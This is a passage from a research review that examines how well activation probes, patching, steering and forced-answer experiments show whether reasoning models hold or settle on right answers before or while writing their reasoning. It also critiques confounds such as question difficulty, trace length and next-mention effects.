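A later result for the same ordinary model makes the gap look less fundamental. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) used the model's activations to predict whether its final answers on GSM8K would be right, with a training set of 7,473 questions. Their AUC peaked at 0.87, above the 0.82 that Zhang and colleagues report for the distilled model's intermediate answers on GSM8K. Predicting final answers is a different task from predicting intermediate ones, but a model's activations can clearly predict correctness even if the model was not trained on long traces.

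### Following activations through a solution

Sun and colleagues studied when right and wrong solutions start to differ. They told the model to begin each step with the word "Step" and to put a marker before its final answer, then recorded the activations just before each "Step" and just before the marker. Between the first two steps, the activations moved almost equally far in right and wrong solutions. Between the last step and the answer marker, they moved an average distance of 115 in right solutions and 102 in wrong ones.

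Classifiers trained on the first steps reached an AUC of about 0.63. The highest AUC, 0.87, came from combining the activations just before the answer marker with their change since the last step. By then the model has finished its working and only has to state the answer, although Sun and colleagues call this prediction mid-reasoning. Averaged over three runs, the best AUC was 0.85. Using only the number of steps gave an AUC of 0.65, and the AUC barely changed when the researchers balanced right and wrong solutions for length.

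The predictor depended heavily on format. Its AUC fell to 0.73 on MATH-500 and 0.64 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. It fell to 0.60 on GSM8K itself when the model could format its solutions freely.

A predictor with a high AUC can also raise many false alarms. In one experiment, Sun and colleagues intervened only where their predictor flagged a likely wrong answer. It flagged 12.3% of the GSM8K test questions, or about 162, but only 90 of those solutions were wrong. They made the model write another step before answering, which corrected 26 of the 90 but turned 14 right solutions wrong.

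Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, avoided training a probe at all. They studied three reasoning models with about 14 billion parameters on science, mathematics and route-finding problems. They divided each trace into N segments of 500 tokens and averaged the activations within each, giving h₁ to h_N. From these they calculated three measures at each layer and averaged them across layers:

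- net change, the distance from h₁ to h_N divided by N
- cumulative change, the sum of the distances between neighbouring segments
- aligned change, the average cosine of the angle between each step and the overall move from h₁ to h_N

The average AUCs were 0.71, 0.74 and 0.73. The activations in correct traces had more net and aligned change but less cumulative change, so they took a more direct path.

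Trace length could produce much of this pattern. Cumulative change adds up more distances in a longer trace, and net change divides by a larger N. Aligned change also tends to fall with length. If the activations moved by equal steps in unrelated directions, the average cosine would be 1/√(N − 1), which is 0.5 for five segments and 0.25 for 17. Wrong traces are usually longer, so all three measures could predict correctness without measuring the quality of the reasoning.

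Another approach is to run a probe at every token and track its score. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabaszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues tested this on four reasoning models, using safety and mathematics tasks. The full sequence of scores separated outcomes better than any single score. Probes on the last token alone did little better than chance, while taking the maximum across tokens gave AUCs of up to 0.95. Zhang and colleagues got good results from last-token activations, but they took those activations at the end of a written answer, where information about that answer is likely to be concentrated.

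### Right answers or easy questions?

A probe could achieve a high AUC by recognising easy questions. Suppose a model's trace for an easy question contains ten intermediate answers, nine of them right, and its trace for a hard question contains ten, two of them right. A probe that recognises only the question gives every answer in the easy trace a score of 0.9 and every answer in the hard trace 0.2.

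There are 11 right answers and 9 wrong ones, which make 99 right-wrong pairs. In 72 pairs, the right answer comes from the easy trace and the wrong one from the hard trace, so the probe ranks them correctly. It ranks 2 pairs incorrectly. In the remaining 25 pairs, both answers come from the same trace and have the same score, and each tie counts as half. The AUC is (72 + 12.5)/99, or 0.85.

This probe is also perfectly calibrated, because 90% of the answers it scores at 0.9 are right and 20% of those it scores at 0.2 are right. But its score stays the same throughout the trace, so it could never show that a model had moved from a right answer to a wrong one.

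Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses the difficulty as an identity:

pooled AUC = λ × AUC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUC between problems

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs whose members come from the same problem. It is 25/99 in the example. It is zero in a study with one attempt and one reading per problem, so that study's AUC cannot measure how well a probe distinguishes right attempts from wrong ones at the same problem.

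Zhang and colleagues took several readings from each trace, so their λ must be very small but not zero. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the MATH test set had 3,380 chunks from 491 questions, or about seven per trace. If 77% of them were right, there were about 2 million right–wrong pairs. A trace with seven answers can contain at most 12 such pairs (three right answers times four wrong ones, or the reverse). That gives about 5,900 within-trace pairs in total, or 0.3% of all pairs. Some traces are much longer than average and would raise this share, but the vast majority of pairs would still come from different questions. With a λ of 0.3%, a probe that improved from chance to perfect within traces would raise the pooled AUC by less than 0.002.

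A high pooled AUC is therefore compatible with both explanations. To test how well difficulty alone could predict success, Bulut scored each of the 192,000 DeepSeek-R1 attempts in a public collection by how often the other attempts at the same problem succeeded. This score uses nothing from the trace, yet its AUC was 0.873, well within the range that studies of probes report.

Bulut also reconstructed a published probe that predicted success from the start of a trace. After four tokens, its pooled AUC was 0.849, but this fell to 0.496 when Bulut compared only attempts at the same problem. The same happened at all ten points tested. A probe that Bulut designed to find differences within problems did detect a small effect, mostly from three problems that the model rarely failed.

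### Comparing answers to the same question

In *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with four open-weight models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They generated 32 solutions to each question and trained probes on activations from 15% of the way through each solution. They then calculated the AUC twice, once across questions, as is usual, and once comparing only right and wrong solutions to the same question.

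| Question set | Average AUC across questions | Average AUC within a question |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Logical deduction | 0.72 | 0.52 |

For the Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which Zhang and colleagues also used, the AUC on GSM8K hardly fell, from 0.63 to 0.62. On the other two datasets, it fell to 0.51.

He and colleagues also compared early probe scores with forced answers for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. Near the start of a solution, a probe could predict fairly well whether the model would succeed. But when they cut the solution there and sampled 128 immediate answers, almost none were right. So an early prediction of success does not show that the model already has the answer.

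These results come from early readings, whereas Zhang and colleagues read the activations just after the model had written an answer. Bulut notes that the conclusion might differ at that point, and He and colleagues' later readings support this. Just before the final answer, an ordinary correctness probe on the distilled Llama model reached a within-question AUC of 0.65 on GSM8K, 0.87 on MATH-500 and 0.92 on logical deduction. When He and colleagues instead trained probes on pairs of right and wrong solutions to the same question, the AUC rose to 0.75 on GSM8K and 0.94 on logical deduction but stayed at 0.87 on MATH-500.

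This is the best evidence that the probes detect more than difficulty, because it compares right and wrong solutions to the same question. But those solutions can still differ in ways that have little to do with checking an answer. For example, He and colleagues counted any answer they could not extract as wrong, so a probe could score higher by detecting garbled solutions.

The timing of an answer can also mislead a probe. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined models that pass activations through the same layers repeatedly, at a point before they had stated an answer. Adding these activations to features of the question raised the AUC by about 0.05. Given a right and a wrong solution to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher in 76% of the 185 pairs where the wrong one stated its answer first, but in only 52% of the other 52 pairs. The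 probe was apparently detecting how soon the model would answer.

In one evaluation that pooled traces from different problems, *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found that a simple rule based on length outperformed two kinds of probe in all 20 runs.

The most relevant comparison for abandoned answers is between a right answer and a later wrong one in the same trace. None of the AUCs above measures this. The closest is from He and colleagues, but they compare separate solutions, while a model that abandons an answer writes the wrong one with the right one still in its context. Researchers could make the comparison with Zhang and colleagues' data by calculating an AUC within each trace that contains both right and wrong answers.

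### Recovering a solution after failed reasoning

In activation patching, an alternative to training a probe, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another and see what the model then writes. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) applies this method to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two instruction-tuned models that are not reasoning models.

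They first had the model solve a GSM8K question step by step and saved its activations at every token in about half of its layers. Then they gave it the same question with an instruction to state only the answer. At the last token of this prompt, they replaced one layer's activations with those saved from one token at the same layer, and let the model continue. They repeated this for every saved token and layer.

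In one question, bamboo that is 20 feet tall grows 30 inches a day, and the model has to work out how many days it will take to reach 600 inches. The original solution left out the starting height and gave 600/30 = 20 days. After one of the patches, the model converted 20 feet to 240 inches, subtracted that from 600 and correctly answered 12 days.

Llama answered 8.7% of questions correctly without written working and 84.6% with it. At least one patch produced the right answer on 99.5% of questions for Llama and 99.7% for Qwen. Patching therefore produced the right answer on nearly all the questions where the written solution had failed.

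Those percentages are less remarkable than they look, because a question counts as recovered if any patch succeeds. Llama's solutions to these questions are about 180 tokens long, so roughly 3,000 patches can be tried on each question. If each patch had an independent 1-in-500 chance of success, at least one would succeed on 99.8% of questions. The patches' outcomes are not independent, but the calculation shows that one success among so many patches means little.

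The share of patches that succeed is more informative. When Llama's original solution was wrong, an average of 12.6% of patches gave the right answer, and the median was 8.1%. The share was usually higher when the original solution was right. Mehrafarin and colleagues also tested whether any disturbance would produce the right answer, by replacing the activations in successful patches with random ones of the same overall size. The model still gave the right answer in 20.7% of cases, so the content of the activations matters for most of the successes but not all.

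It is also doubtful that the activations held a finished solution. Patches from the first quarter of Llama's solution succeeded more often (33.6%) than those from the last quarter (22.0%), although the answer should be easier to find near the end. After a patch, the model was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out full working and 10.8% when it gave only an answer. Many patches may only have made the model reason step by step despite the instruction not to. The results would then be closer to continuation answers than to evidence of a stored solution.

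In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) extended the experiment to 25 tasks with the same two models. They trained probes to predict which saved activations would lead to the right answer after patching. The probes' average AUC was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

For each question, they then averaged the activations that had worked and subtracted half the average of those that had not. When they turned each model's activations in that direction before it answered, accuracy without step-by-step prompting rose from 46% to 85% for Llama and from 52% to 86% for Qwen. Both models did better this way than with step-by-step reasoning.

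But Mehrafarin and Konstas needed the correct answer to build each direction, because they sorted the activations by whether they led to it. On a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes", the activations that lead to the right answer may be ones that favour "yes", and a direction built from them would push the model towards that word. When they averaged the directions across a task, accuracy returned to about its original level. A model they trained to predict the direction from the question alone did not help either. The experiment shows that a small change in the activations can produce the right answer, but not that the model could have found that change itself.

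### Does the model use the information?

A model may not use the information that a probe detects in its activations. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model with only 3 million parameters uses such information. They trained it on a number puzzle in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target and can go back after a bad move. After each move, researchers can determine exactly whether the target is still reachable.

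By the end of the model's working, probes could predict with an AUC of about 0.94 whether it would solve the puzzle. Nwadike and colleagues then tried to improve the model's reasoning by pushing its activations in particular directions. They tried the probes' own directions, the difference between average activations in right and wrong cases, and directions optimised to make right answers more likely. None of these consistently improved the model's reasoning.

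He and colleagues had more success with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Pushing its activations towards those of successful solutions raised accuracy on GSM8K from 79.3% to 84.6% and on MATH-500 from 42.0% to 47.3%. The samples were probably small. Both pairs of percentages fit 150 questions, which would make each gain a net eight questions. On logical deduction, the figures fit 75 questions and a net gain of one, with 11 wrong answers corrected and 10 right answers made wrong.

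Most of the effect came from pushing the activations early in the solution, where right and wrong attempts are hardest to tell apart. On GSM8K and MATH-500, pushing them in the last phase changed no answers, even though probes detect correctness best there. A late push has less chance to change the outcome because little text is left to write.

A model's activations can also contain information about an error without that information affecting the final answer. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tested five models on multi-step problems after inserting an error into the text they were working from, without telling them. A simple probe detected these errors with an AUC above 0.98, but its score did not predict whether the error would reach the final answer.

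## Is the final answer settled before the reasoning is written?

The probes in the previous section estimate whether an answer is right. Other probes predict which answer the model will end with, some before it has written any reasoning. If the final answer is already fixed at that point, a model that is going to end with a wrong answer will abandon any right answer it reaches along the way.

A model's final answer can be predictable before the reasoning is written without being settled. It is predictable if someone who reads the early activations can guess it better than chance, and settled if the model would give the same answer whatever the reasoning contained. Suppose a model starts out leaning towards one answer, and its reasoning overturns that leaning in one case out of ten. A probe that detects the leaning will predict the final answer correctly nine times out of ten, even though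 the reasoning could have changed any of the answers.

To show that an answer is settled, researchers have to change the reasoning or the activations and see whether the answer changes too. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) similarly distinguishes a readable answer from a settled one in models that reason in their activations rather than in text. In those models, a right answer can become readable at an intermediate step while later steps still affect the decision.

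### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. None is a reasoning model, but all were prompted to think step by step. They answered two-choice questions about whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from statements about an ordering, whether an action was socially acceptable, or whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

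For each of 500 training questions, the researchers recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning. They averaged these separately for the questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and those it answered "no", then took the difference:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

The result, w, is a direction in activation space. A new question scores high if its activations point the same way. The order of the two options was random, so the probe could not rely on the option letter.

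| Task | AUC across the five models | Average change in accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | +1.2 points |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 points |
| Sports plausibility | 0.808–0.961 | +9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | +9.7 points |

The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task, but never on logical deduction. Cox and colleagues' explanation is that models work out the answers to those questions during the reasoning, and that this is why reasoning improves their accuracy. The averages support this only in part. Reasoning helped about as much on sport as on logical deduction, yet the sports answers were much easier to predict. On logical deduction, the model that gained most from reasoning (Gemma 2 9B, by 24 points) also had the highest AUC.

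The type of question may matter as much as whether it requires reasoning. All the anachronism questions ask about the same property, so a probe can succeed by detecting something like "impossible". Multiple-choice questions are harder for a simple probe because option B means something different in each question. This may be why single-token probes did so poorly for Boppana and colleagues.

One result also shows how a study could overestimate the number of right answers that reasoning loses. Qwen 2.5 1.5B got 77.6% of the anachronism questions right when it answered directly and 67.2% when it reasoned first. Most of that drop probably came from the different prompts used in the two conditions rather than from the reasoning, because the model's activations before the reasoning began predicted almost all of its final answers, including the wrong ones (AUC 0.988).

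### Removing or replacing the reasoning

Cox and colleagues also tested whether the answers depended on the reasoning. For each model and task, they took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly and replaced its reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations, this changed no more than 20% of the answers.

They then replaced the reasoning with a version that another model had edited to imply the opposite answer. On anachronisms, this changed between 52% and 78% of the answers, depending on the model. So these answers were not settled before the reasoning, even though they were almost perfectly predictable and the models could give them without any reasoning.

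Gemma 2 9B shows the same pattern on the sports questions. Its AUC was 0.956, yet removing the reasoning changed 52% of its answers. Some of those changes may be a reaction to the odd prompt, which had an ellipsis where the worked examples had reasoning.

### Pushing the activations towards another answer

The researchers also tried to change the answer by steering, or adding a multiple of w to the model's activations at every token it generates. They compared w with random directions of the same length at right angles to it, because a large enough disturbance can reduce a model to guessing, which would change the answer to a two-way question half the time. The random directions changed up to about half of the answers. Steering along w changed more, especially in the two largest models.

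This shows that w affects the answer, but not that it changed an earlier decision. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that they also steered the tokens that state the answer, so steering those tokens could have produced the effect.

The reasoning in the steered outputs doesn't resolve this. In some cases the model invented a premise to fit the new answer, such as Lionel Messi being a basketball player. In others it reasoned correctly and then stated the opposite conclusion. Another model classified 108 of 200 randomly sampled steered outputs as having both a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow, so steering evidently often damaged the reasoning as a whole.

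The results were weaker for GPT-OSS-20B, the one reasoning model in the study. Its AUC was much lower than the other models' on every task except anachronisms, where it still exceeded 0.9. Even on anachronisms, steering along w changed barely more answers than steering in a random direction. Cox and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning makes a reasoning model's answer depend more on the text it writes. Their method may also be a poor fit for this model.

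### Deciding whether to use a tool

A second study, *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), had more success at steering reasoning models. It examined how Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B chose between calling a tool, such as a weather service, and replying without one. On two benchmarks, probes predicted this choice before the first token of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9 for both models. The AUC dropped at about 5% of the way through the trace but was close to 1 by the end.

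The probes' predictions before and after the reasoning agreed more than 80% of the time. On one benchmark, about 57% of the questions call for a tool, so two unrelated predictions with that split would agree about 51% of the time. The agreement is therefore far above chance, but the prediction still changed during the reasoning in up to a fifth of cases.

Some of this predictability may come from the prompt. The benchmark lists the available tools with each question, and the list can be empty. A probe that detected an empty list could predict those cases without measuring any decision.

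At the strongest setting, steering changed between 11% and 79% of the choices, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. As a control, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task, and no choices changed. In one example, a user asked the model to play "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. The model declined, but after steering it set the volume to 100.

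This is good evidence that the direction influences the choice. But the researchers steered throughout the output, so the result doesn't show when the model made the choice. Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer when it reasoned. On one benchmark, steering away from tools changed 49% of its choices with reasoning and 18% without. The difference would probably be smaller if the choice had been settled before the reasoning. Steering may have worked partly through the reasoning text, or it may just have had more tokens to act on.

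### How often forced answers change

Forcing the model to answer after each sentence of its reasoning tests, without a probe, whether the answer is settled from the start. If it is, the forced answer should be the same every time. Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed on only 32% of queries, averaged over four very different tasks. The table shows the share of queries on which the forced answer changed at least once. The middle column counts only changes that survived the smoothing described in the first section.

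| Task | Qwen3-4B, any change | Qwen3-4B, after smoothing | GPT-OSS-20B at high effort, any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 2.3% | 1.2% | 12.7% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 41.4% | 33.0% | 43.9% |
| Writing a search query | 46.5% | 37.0% | 25.3% |
| Mathematics with a numerical answer | 80.6% | 76.5% | 90.1% |

The sample contained 500 mathematics problems and 1,000 queries of each other type. Weighted by those numbers, the average for Qwen3-4B is 37% for any change and 31% after smoothing, so the published figure appears to describe smoothed trajectories. Excluding the tool queries raises the averages to 51% and 43%.

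Answers changed more often on harder questions. The share with at least one change was 61% on Humanity's Last Exam (a set of expert-level questions), 65% on GPQA Diamond and 73% on AIME 2026. The AIME figure is uncertain because the percentages fit a sample of only 11 problems.

The word "early" in the title of Datta and colleagues' paper, *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, is a poor description of the traces in which the answer changed. For Qwen3-4B, the answer in those traces typically stopped changing somewhat past the middle, with about 36% of the reasoning coming after the last change on multiple-choice questions and 43% on mathematics. A later section covers whether ending the trace at that point would save computation.

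Even if a model's answer stays the same throughout its reasoning, it was not necessarily settled beforehand, because different reasoning might have changed it.

### Easy and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues compared questions that mostly need recall with questions that need several steps. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of general-knowledge questions, and on GPQA Diamond. They tracked each model's final option with a probe, forced answers and the text reader mentioned in the first section.

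On MMLU-Redux, the text reader lagged behind the other two methods, which were accurate from the beginning. Boppana and colleagues report that their best probes were 88% accurate, averaged over all positions in the traces. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together, so the written reasoning seems to have kept pace with the information in the activations.

They measured how much faster the text reader's accuracy changed than the probe's over the course of the trace. A value near zero means the two improved at about the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the value was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. The values for GPT-OSS 120B were closer together, at 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA Diamond.

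Model size had a similar effect. Among DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller models distilled from it, larger models' final answers were generally easier to predict at the start of the reasoning. Boppana and colleagues suggest that larger models have more of the answers stored in their parameters. A smaller model may therefore need to reason through a question that a larger one can answer from memory.

Some of DeepSeek-R1's answers look settled before the reasoning is written. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces (41%), the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% from start to finish. On a history question, the model wrote that it needed to recall a term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's prediction never changed.

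A high probability at a single point is weaker evidence that the final answer is settled. When asked what a line of code would output in Python 3, DeepSeek-R1 first applied Python 2's rules, and the probe's confidence in option B rose to 90%. At the 38th step, the model's reasoning addressed the difference between the versions, and both the reasoning and the probe's prediction switched to another option.

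### Answers that the model has to work out

The strongest evidence against early decisions comes from tasks that require a chain of calculations. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) prompted nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters to write out their steps while solving problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". They trained a separate probe for each token position, layer and variable to predict the variable's value, a single digit. The training and test problems had no sums in common, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising them.

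Before the working began, the best probes for A were right only 18–26% of the time. Five of the nine models had exactly the same accuracy, 17.8%, which suggests their probes simply gave the most common digit. During the working, accuracy for A rose to 93–100%. For values that needed one calculation, such as B, the probes were already 29–67% accurate before the working. When the problem stated a value outright, the probes read it with 100% accuracy, so they could detect information that was there.

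Kudo and colleagues then used activation patching, replacing activations from one problem with those from another. Once the reasoning was complete, replacing its activations could change the final answer, but replacing those from the problem statement could not. The answer depended most on the latest steps. For these problems, the final answer was neither predictable nor settled before the reasoning was written.

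In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same for a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, and for a 7-billion-parameter model they trained on their tasks. One task was to decide whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a sequence. The models counted through the sequence in their reasoning, and the researchers used a probe to try to predict the final answer after each digit.

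| Point in the count | Qwen3-32B | Specially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| After the third-last digit | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| After the second-last digit | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| After the last digit | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Guessing would give 0.5. The probe found no sign of the answer until the count was finished, even though the whole sequence was in the prompt and a model that had worked out the answer in advance could have held it in its activations. On another task, which asked whether two points in a network were connected, a probe could read the answer only after the model had traced a complete path or loop.

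On commonsense and general-knowledge questions, Xu and colleagues could predict the answer much earlier. But these early predictions were correct less often than the answers the model gave without reasoning. The researchers interpret the early signal as a rough impression of the answer rather than the result of a plan.

### How much the content of the reasoning matters

Ballon and colleagues replaced reasoning traces with text of the same length and then forced the model to answer. If every answer were settled in advance, the choice of text would not affect it. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to no reasoning for three Qwen3 models and two GPT-OSS models on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

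| Text in place of the reasoning | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 points |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 points |
| A trace from another question | −18.4 to +3.0 points |
| The model's own trace, with its tokens shuffled | +0.3 to +10.8 points |

Random tokens had little effect, so length alone does not explain the benefit of reasoning. Traces from other questions, which have the form of reasoning but the wrong content, mostly lowered accuracy, by 18.4 points in the worst case. No model got more than 50.4% of the questions right without reasoning, so the model with the largest drop must have lost more than a third of its right answers, which means those answers had not been settled.

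Shuffled traces helped somewhat, perhaps because they still contained the answer or words associated with it.

These are averages over sets of questions. A rise of 33 points means reasoning changed the outcome on at least 33% of the questions, but many of the other answers may have been fixed from the start. Ballon and colleagues also found that the models' confidence rose as the trace went on, for wrong answers as well as right ones.

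Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tried to find the sentence at which an answer becomes firm. They made GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B give an answer after every sentence of their reasoning on mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA Diamond. The model's confidence usually rose in one large jump rather than gradually. In GPT-OSS-20B's traces, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The jump came after 13–23% of the tokens in Gemma's traces and after 43–68% in GPT-OSS-20B's.

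Before the jump, the models often favoured other answers and then dropped them. In GPT-OSS-20B's mathematics traces, those answers had an average probability of 0.69. After the jump, confidence stayed high in every trace.

The researchers then changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's AIME 2025 traces by up to 5. When they changed a fifth of the numbers before the jump, 61% of the final answers stayed the same, compared with 95% when they changed a fifth of those after it. When they changed half of the numbers, 27% and 72% stayed the same. The text after the jump clearly matters less, but changing half of its numbers still changed more than a quarter of the answers. Scalena and colleagues' conclusion that it has little to no influence is therefore too strong.

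How they selected traces also limits what the study can show about abandoned answers. They left out questions that the model got right without reasoning, and traces in which the probability of the right answer rose by less than 0.5. This leaves, in effect, only traces that end with the right answer, so none of them can contain a correct answer that the model abandoned.

### The final answer or the next word?

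All the probe results so far share a possible flaw. Just before a model writes the name of an option, its activations must contain the information needed to produce it, so a probe that appears to have found the model's decision may only be detecting that name.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, designed a test that separates the candidate a model is about to mention from its final answer. They used synthetic puzzles with several named candidates, only one of them right. Qwen3.5-4B worked through the puzzles with its reasoning mode off and a prompt asking it to write out its reasoning. The researchers selected traces that ended with the right answer but mentioned a wrong candidate before the right one. One token before the first mention of a wrong candidate, the next candidate and the final answer necessarily differ.

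At that point, they trained two probes of the same design, one to predict which candidate the model would mention next and the other to predict its final answer. The table gives each probe's accuracy, with chance accuracy in brackets. Chance accuracy is slightly higher for the next mention because the right candidate is never an option there.

| Model and task | Next mention | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
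| Qwen3.5-4B, synthetic puzzles | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, synthetic puzzles | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) |

The logical deduction row is weaker evidence, because it includes points after the model had already named the right answer.

Han and colleagues compare the probes by subtracting chance from each accuracy and taking the difference. For Qwen3.5-4B on the synthetic puzzles, this is (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186), or about 0.70. The probes predicted the next mention almost perfectly, but they predicted the final answer only slightly better than chance.

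The probe predicted the final answer well only when the model was about to write it. Sixteen tokens before the model first named the answer in its conclusion, the probe's accuracy was 0.182, no better than chance. It rose to 0.393 four tokens before the name and 0.857 one token before, then fell to 0.389 two tokens after. A study that tested the probe only just before the model named the answer would have found it highly accurate.

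The probe might have been too weak to find the answer earlier. Han and colleagues tested this by injecting an artificial signal for the right answer into the activations. With a tenth of the full signal, accuracy rose from 0.221 to 0.317, so the probe could detect a fairly faint signal of that kind. The model may still represent its answer in another form that the probe would miss.

They also replaced the activations just before one candidate's name with those from just before another's. The model then wrote the second candidate 70% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. This experiment was exploratory, but it suggests that a model can be made to mention a different candidate without changing its final answer.

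Han and colleagues found the reverse order when they tested Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned on, using 467 MMLU questions and a probe that could draw on the whole trace so far. They again looked at points where the next option mentioned was not the final one. The final-answer probe beat its baseline by 0.628, compared with 0.230 for the next-mention probe. Even before the model had mentioned any option, the final-answer probe was 0.402 above its baseline. A letter the model had just written cannot explain that result, which fits the early predictions that Boppana and colleagues obtained on similar questions.

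It is not clear why the order reversed, because the model, task, type of probe and points in the trace all changed at once. Han and colleagues tried to separate the model from the task, but on the synthetic puzzles the probes for the next mention did not train reliably. Their result therefore does not invalidate the earlier probe studies, but it does mean that a probe reading taken shortly before a model names a candidate is weak evidence that the model favours it. In a failing trace, a probe could detect the right answer only because the model is about to mention and reject it.

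### Which answers form early?

Xu and colleagues compared tasks within one model, Qwen3-32B. They applied a probe to its activations during the first five tokens of reasoning and counted how often the probe predicted the final answer with high confidence. This happened on 16.2% of commonsense questions, 12.4% of MMLU questions, 1.2% of GPQA questions and none of the odd-or-even counting problems. When they skipped the reasoning in those cases, average accuracy across their 12 tasks fell by only 0.03 points. Their threshold was strict, so the percentages probably understate how many answers form early, but the order of the tasks agrees with the other studies.

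Answers are most likely to be settled before the reasoning starts when the model is choosing a tool or only needs to recall something. Yes-or-no judgements are also highly predictable at that point, but misleading reasoning can overturn many of them. On hard science questions, the answer mostly develops during the reasoning. In multi-step arithmetic and counting, little about the answer can be predicted until the model has done the work.

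Most studies of abandoned answers use mathematics and hard science questions, where a model is least likely to have settled on its answer before writing out its reasoning. A right answer that appears partway through that reasoning could be a real intermediate result, though it could also be a guess.

### An early right answer under each claim

Suppose a model is forced to answer after the tenth sentence of a trace and answers correctly, but its final answer is wrong. The two claims lead to different predictions about the activations and about what would happen if the model reasoned again from that sentence.

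If final answers are predictable but not settled, the model may have favoured the right answer before switching to a wrong one. In that case, a probe for the final answer should point to the right answer at the tenth sentence and to the wrong one later, and some new continuations from the tenth sentence should reach the right answer. Such cases could exist even if the probe is right nine times out of ten, since they could be among its errors.

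If the wrong answer was settled before the reasoning, the model never held the right one, and the correct forced answer came from a guess or from the words just before the cut. A probe should then favour the wrong answer both at the start and at the tenth sentence, and nearly all new continuations should end wrong. On a few mathematics problems, Zhou and colleagues' model lost a right answer in most of its traces. These might be examples, although a mistake the model is likely to make late in the reasoning would produce the same pattern.

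The model may also have settled on the right answer but failed to state it. The probe would then keep predicting the right answer until the end. Some steered outputs in Cox and colleagues' experiment look similar, with sound reasoning followed by the opposite conclusion, but there, steering caused the mismatch.

In traces where Llama 3.2 3B made arithmetic mistakes and ended with a wrong answer, Kudo and colleagues often found that their probe had read the correct value of a variable at an earlier step. The model seems to have computed the value and then lost it, but the evidence is limited, as they show individual examples and give no rate.

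Han and colleagues report figures for 102 MMLU questions that Qwen3-8B answered wrongly. At the points they tested, the final-answer probe gave the model's eventual wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the right answer 11.5% of the time, so the activations usually favoured the wrong answer already. When the probe did not give the eventual answer, it gave the right one 57% of the time, compared with a third if it had chosen evenly among the other three options. The model may have leaned towards the right answer at those moments. But at all these points the model was about to mention an option other than its final one, so the probe may again have been detecting which option would be mentioned next.

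## What happens between the right answer and the wrong one?

Researchers can study how a model loses a right answer by reading the part of the trace where this happens, or by running an experiment in which they change something and see whether the final answer changes. Reading can cover thousands of traces, but only an experiment can show what caused the loss.

### Errors in the text

Caldarella and colleagues examined 4,842 traces in which models that reason about images had abandoned a correct answer. For each trace, they found the last line after which a forced answer was right. They then gave another model, Qwen3.6-35B, the trace up to that line, the full trace and, where available, the image. This judge model had to decide which kind of error the added text had introduced:

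- a visual error, such as a wrong count, label or spatial relation
- a calculation error, which includes choosing the wrong formula
- a logical error, which covers most other failures, from contradictions to changes of answer that nothing in the text supports

They report the shares separately for five models on six question sets. The table gives the simple average of the five models' shares on each set.

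| Question set | Visual | Calculation | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D | 53% | 1% | 46% |
| MMStar | 52% | 6% | 42% |
| MathVision | 50% | 10% | 41% |
| VMCBench | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| MathVista | 43% | 13% | 44% |
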